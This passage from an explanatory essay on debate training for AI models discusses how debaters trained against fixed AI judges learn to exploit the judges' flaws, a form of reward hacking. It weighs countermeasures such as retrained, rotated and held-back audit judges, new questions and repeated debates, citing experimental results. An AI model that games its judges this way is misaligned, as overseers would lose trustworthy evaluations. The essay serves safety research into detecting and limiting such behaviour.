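The post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit the judge's flaws unless something counteracts this. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, makes a similar argument about AI models that train on their own verdicts. A critic is one way to counteract this exploitation. Organisers could also change the judge, the questions or the number of debates, but researchers have tested little of this during debate training.

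| Measure | What it should do | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the judge | Correct mistakes as debaters find them | Image recognition, using known answers |
| Rotate judges or panels | Make it less rewarding to exploit one judge | Apparently none |
| Hold some judges back | Show when debaters have adapted to the others | A proposal only |
| Use new questions | Expose tricks that work only on familiar cases | Mathematics problems the solver hadn't trained on |
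| Repeat the debate | Catch flaws that one debate missed | A proposal only |

Retraining the judge worked well in a simple setting. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a judge had to identify an image from 4 of its 36 squares. With a judge that never changed, a single adviser's answers became less accurate the harder it worked to persuade the judge, by 3.1% to 22.8% depending on the image set. Adding an opponent prevented this decline, but debate was at most 2.9% better than an adviser that showed the judge random squares.

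The judge did much better when it trained on the evidence that the debaters chose. It then identified 95.8% of handwritten digits with a single adviser, and at most 92.3% when the adviser had an opponent. A judge trained and tested on random squares identified about 61%.

In that experiment, retraining the judge helped more than giving the adviser an opponent. But the judge learned from correct labels, so in the doctor's dilemma, developers could retrain a judge this way only on the factual parts.

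Rotating judges doesn't require an answer key. Suppose a trick raises a debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points with one judge in ten and has no effect on the others. If that one judge decides every debate, the debater gains 30 points from the trick. If the organisers draw a judge at random for each debate, the debater gains only 3 points on average. The debater might then do better to use those words for a stronger argument that appeals to every judge.

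However, training still rewards a trick that gains only 3 points if it has no downside for the debater. Rotating judges also has no effect on a bias that the whole pool shares, and Kohli's results suggest that AI judges from different companies share many biases.

Rotating judges would also limit how much any one judge's unusual moral views affect training, but only if the debaters can't tell who is judging. If they can, they may learn separate tricks for each judge.

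### Judges held back for auditing

Rotation is meant to weaken the incentive to exploit judges, but it doesn't show whether debaters still exploit them. To find out, the organisers could keep some judges out of training and use them only to check the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* proposes something like this for tasks without clear answers, using a more powerful AI judge in place of an answer key. People would set the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the procedure.

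In the doctor's case, both groups of judges could compare arguments for silence from an early and a late version of the same debater. Suppose the training judges prefer the late version 65% of the time and the held-back judges prefer it 55% of the time. With about 400 verdicts from each group, a gap this large would usually be statistically significant. If the organisers had divided the judges at random, the gap would suggest that the debater had adapted to its training judges in particular.

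If both groups preferred the late version equally, the debater might have found either better arguments or a bias that both groups share. Some of the held-back judges should therefore differ from the training judges, for example by having more time or medical expertise.

A second strong AI judge may not differ enough from the first to catch its mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong solutions in 14 of 20 sets of results. The mistakes of the strongest judges, Gemini and Claude Opus, were heavily skewed this way whenever they read a debate. If one of them accepts a bad argument in training, the other may well accept it in the audit. The weakest judge accepted wrong solutions about as often as it rejected right ones, but having a different pattern of mistakes doesn't make it a better auditor.

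The organisers could also include factual claims with known answers in moral debates, such as how quickly treatment stops an infection from spreading. If judges became worse at assessing these claims while debaters became more persuasive, that would be a clear warning. Google DeepMind's results with a weaker judge suggest tracking how quickly accuracy falls, which may matter more than the judge's initial accuracy.

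An audit loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between debaters. If they train 20 versions and keep the one that the held-back judges rate highest, they are selecting for those judges' weaknesses too. They should use the audit mainly to decide when to stop training or investigate, and replace the held-back judges if the audit's results have influenced training.

### New questions and repeated debates

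Testing on new dilemmas would catch a debater that had only learned persuasive lines about familiar ones, but not one that had learned more general tricks. Google DeepMind's researchers tested the solver on problems it hadn't trained on, and without a critic the judge's approval still rose while accuracy fell, so the solver's tricks evidently carried over to new problems. A debater that had learned to sound like a kindly doctor could probably use the same voice in a dispute about a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

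Changing how the final question reaches the judge may be more useful. In the debate about primes, the organisers could stop Bob from steering towards 91 by randomly choosing which number to check. But if Alice had made a real mistake, a random check would probably miss it, so the judge would lose the main benefit of having Bob. As a compromise, Bob could choose the question, and the organisers could then reword it for a second jury that hasn't seen the debate. In the doctor's case, if the debaters had steered the first jury towards the promise alone, the second jury could consider the promise and the danger together. Nobody seems to have tested this during training.

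Repeating the whole debate might catch flaws that one critic happened to miss. UK AISI suggests putting an AI system's research paper through several debates and using the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, five debates would all miss it only 0.24% of the time. But if the paper exploited a blind spot that the judge has in every debate, it would pass all five.

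This rule can also reject sound papers. A sound paper with a 90% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 59% of the time. That may be acceptable if it keeps out a dangerous paper, since the developers can always write another. In the doctor's case, requiring five verdicts in favor of telling before the doctor may speak would strongly favor silence, and any harm from the extra caution would fall on the wife.
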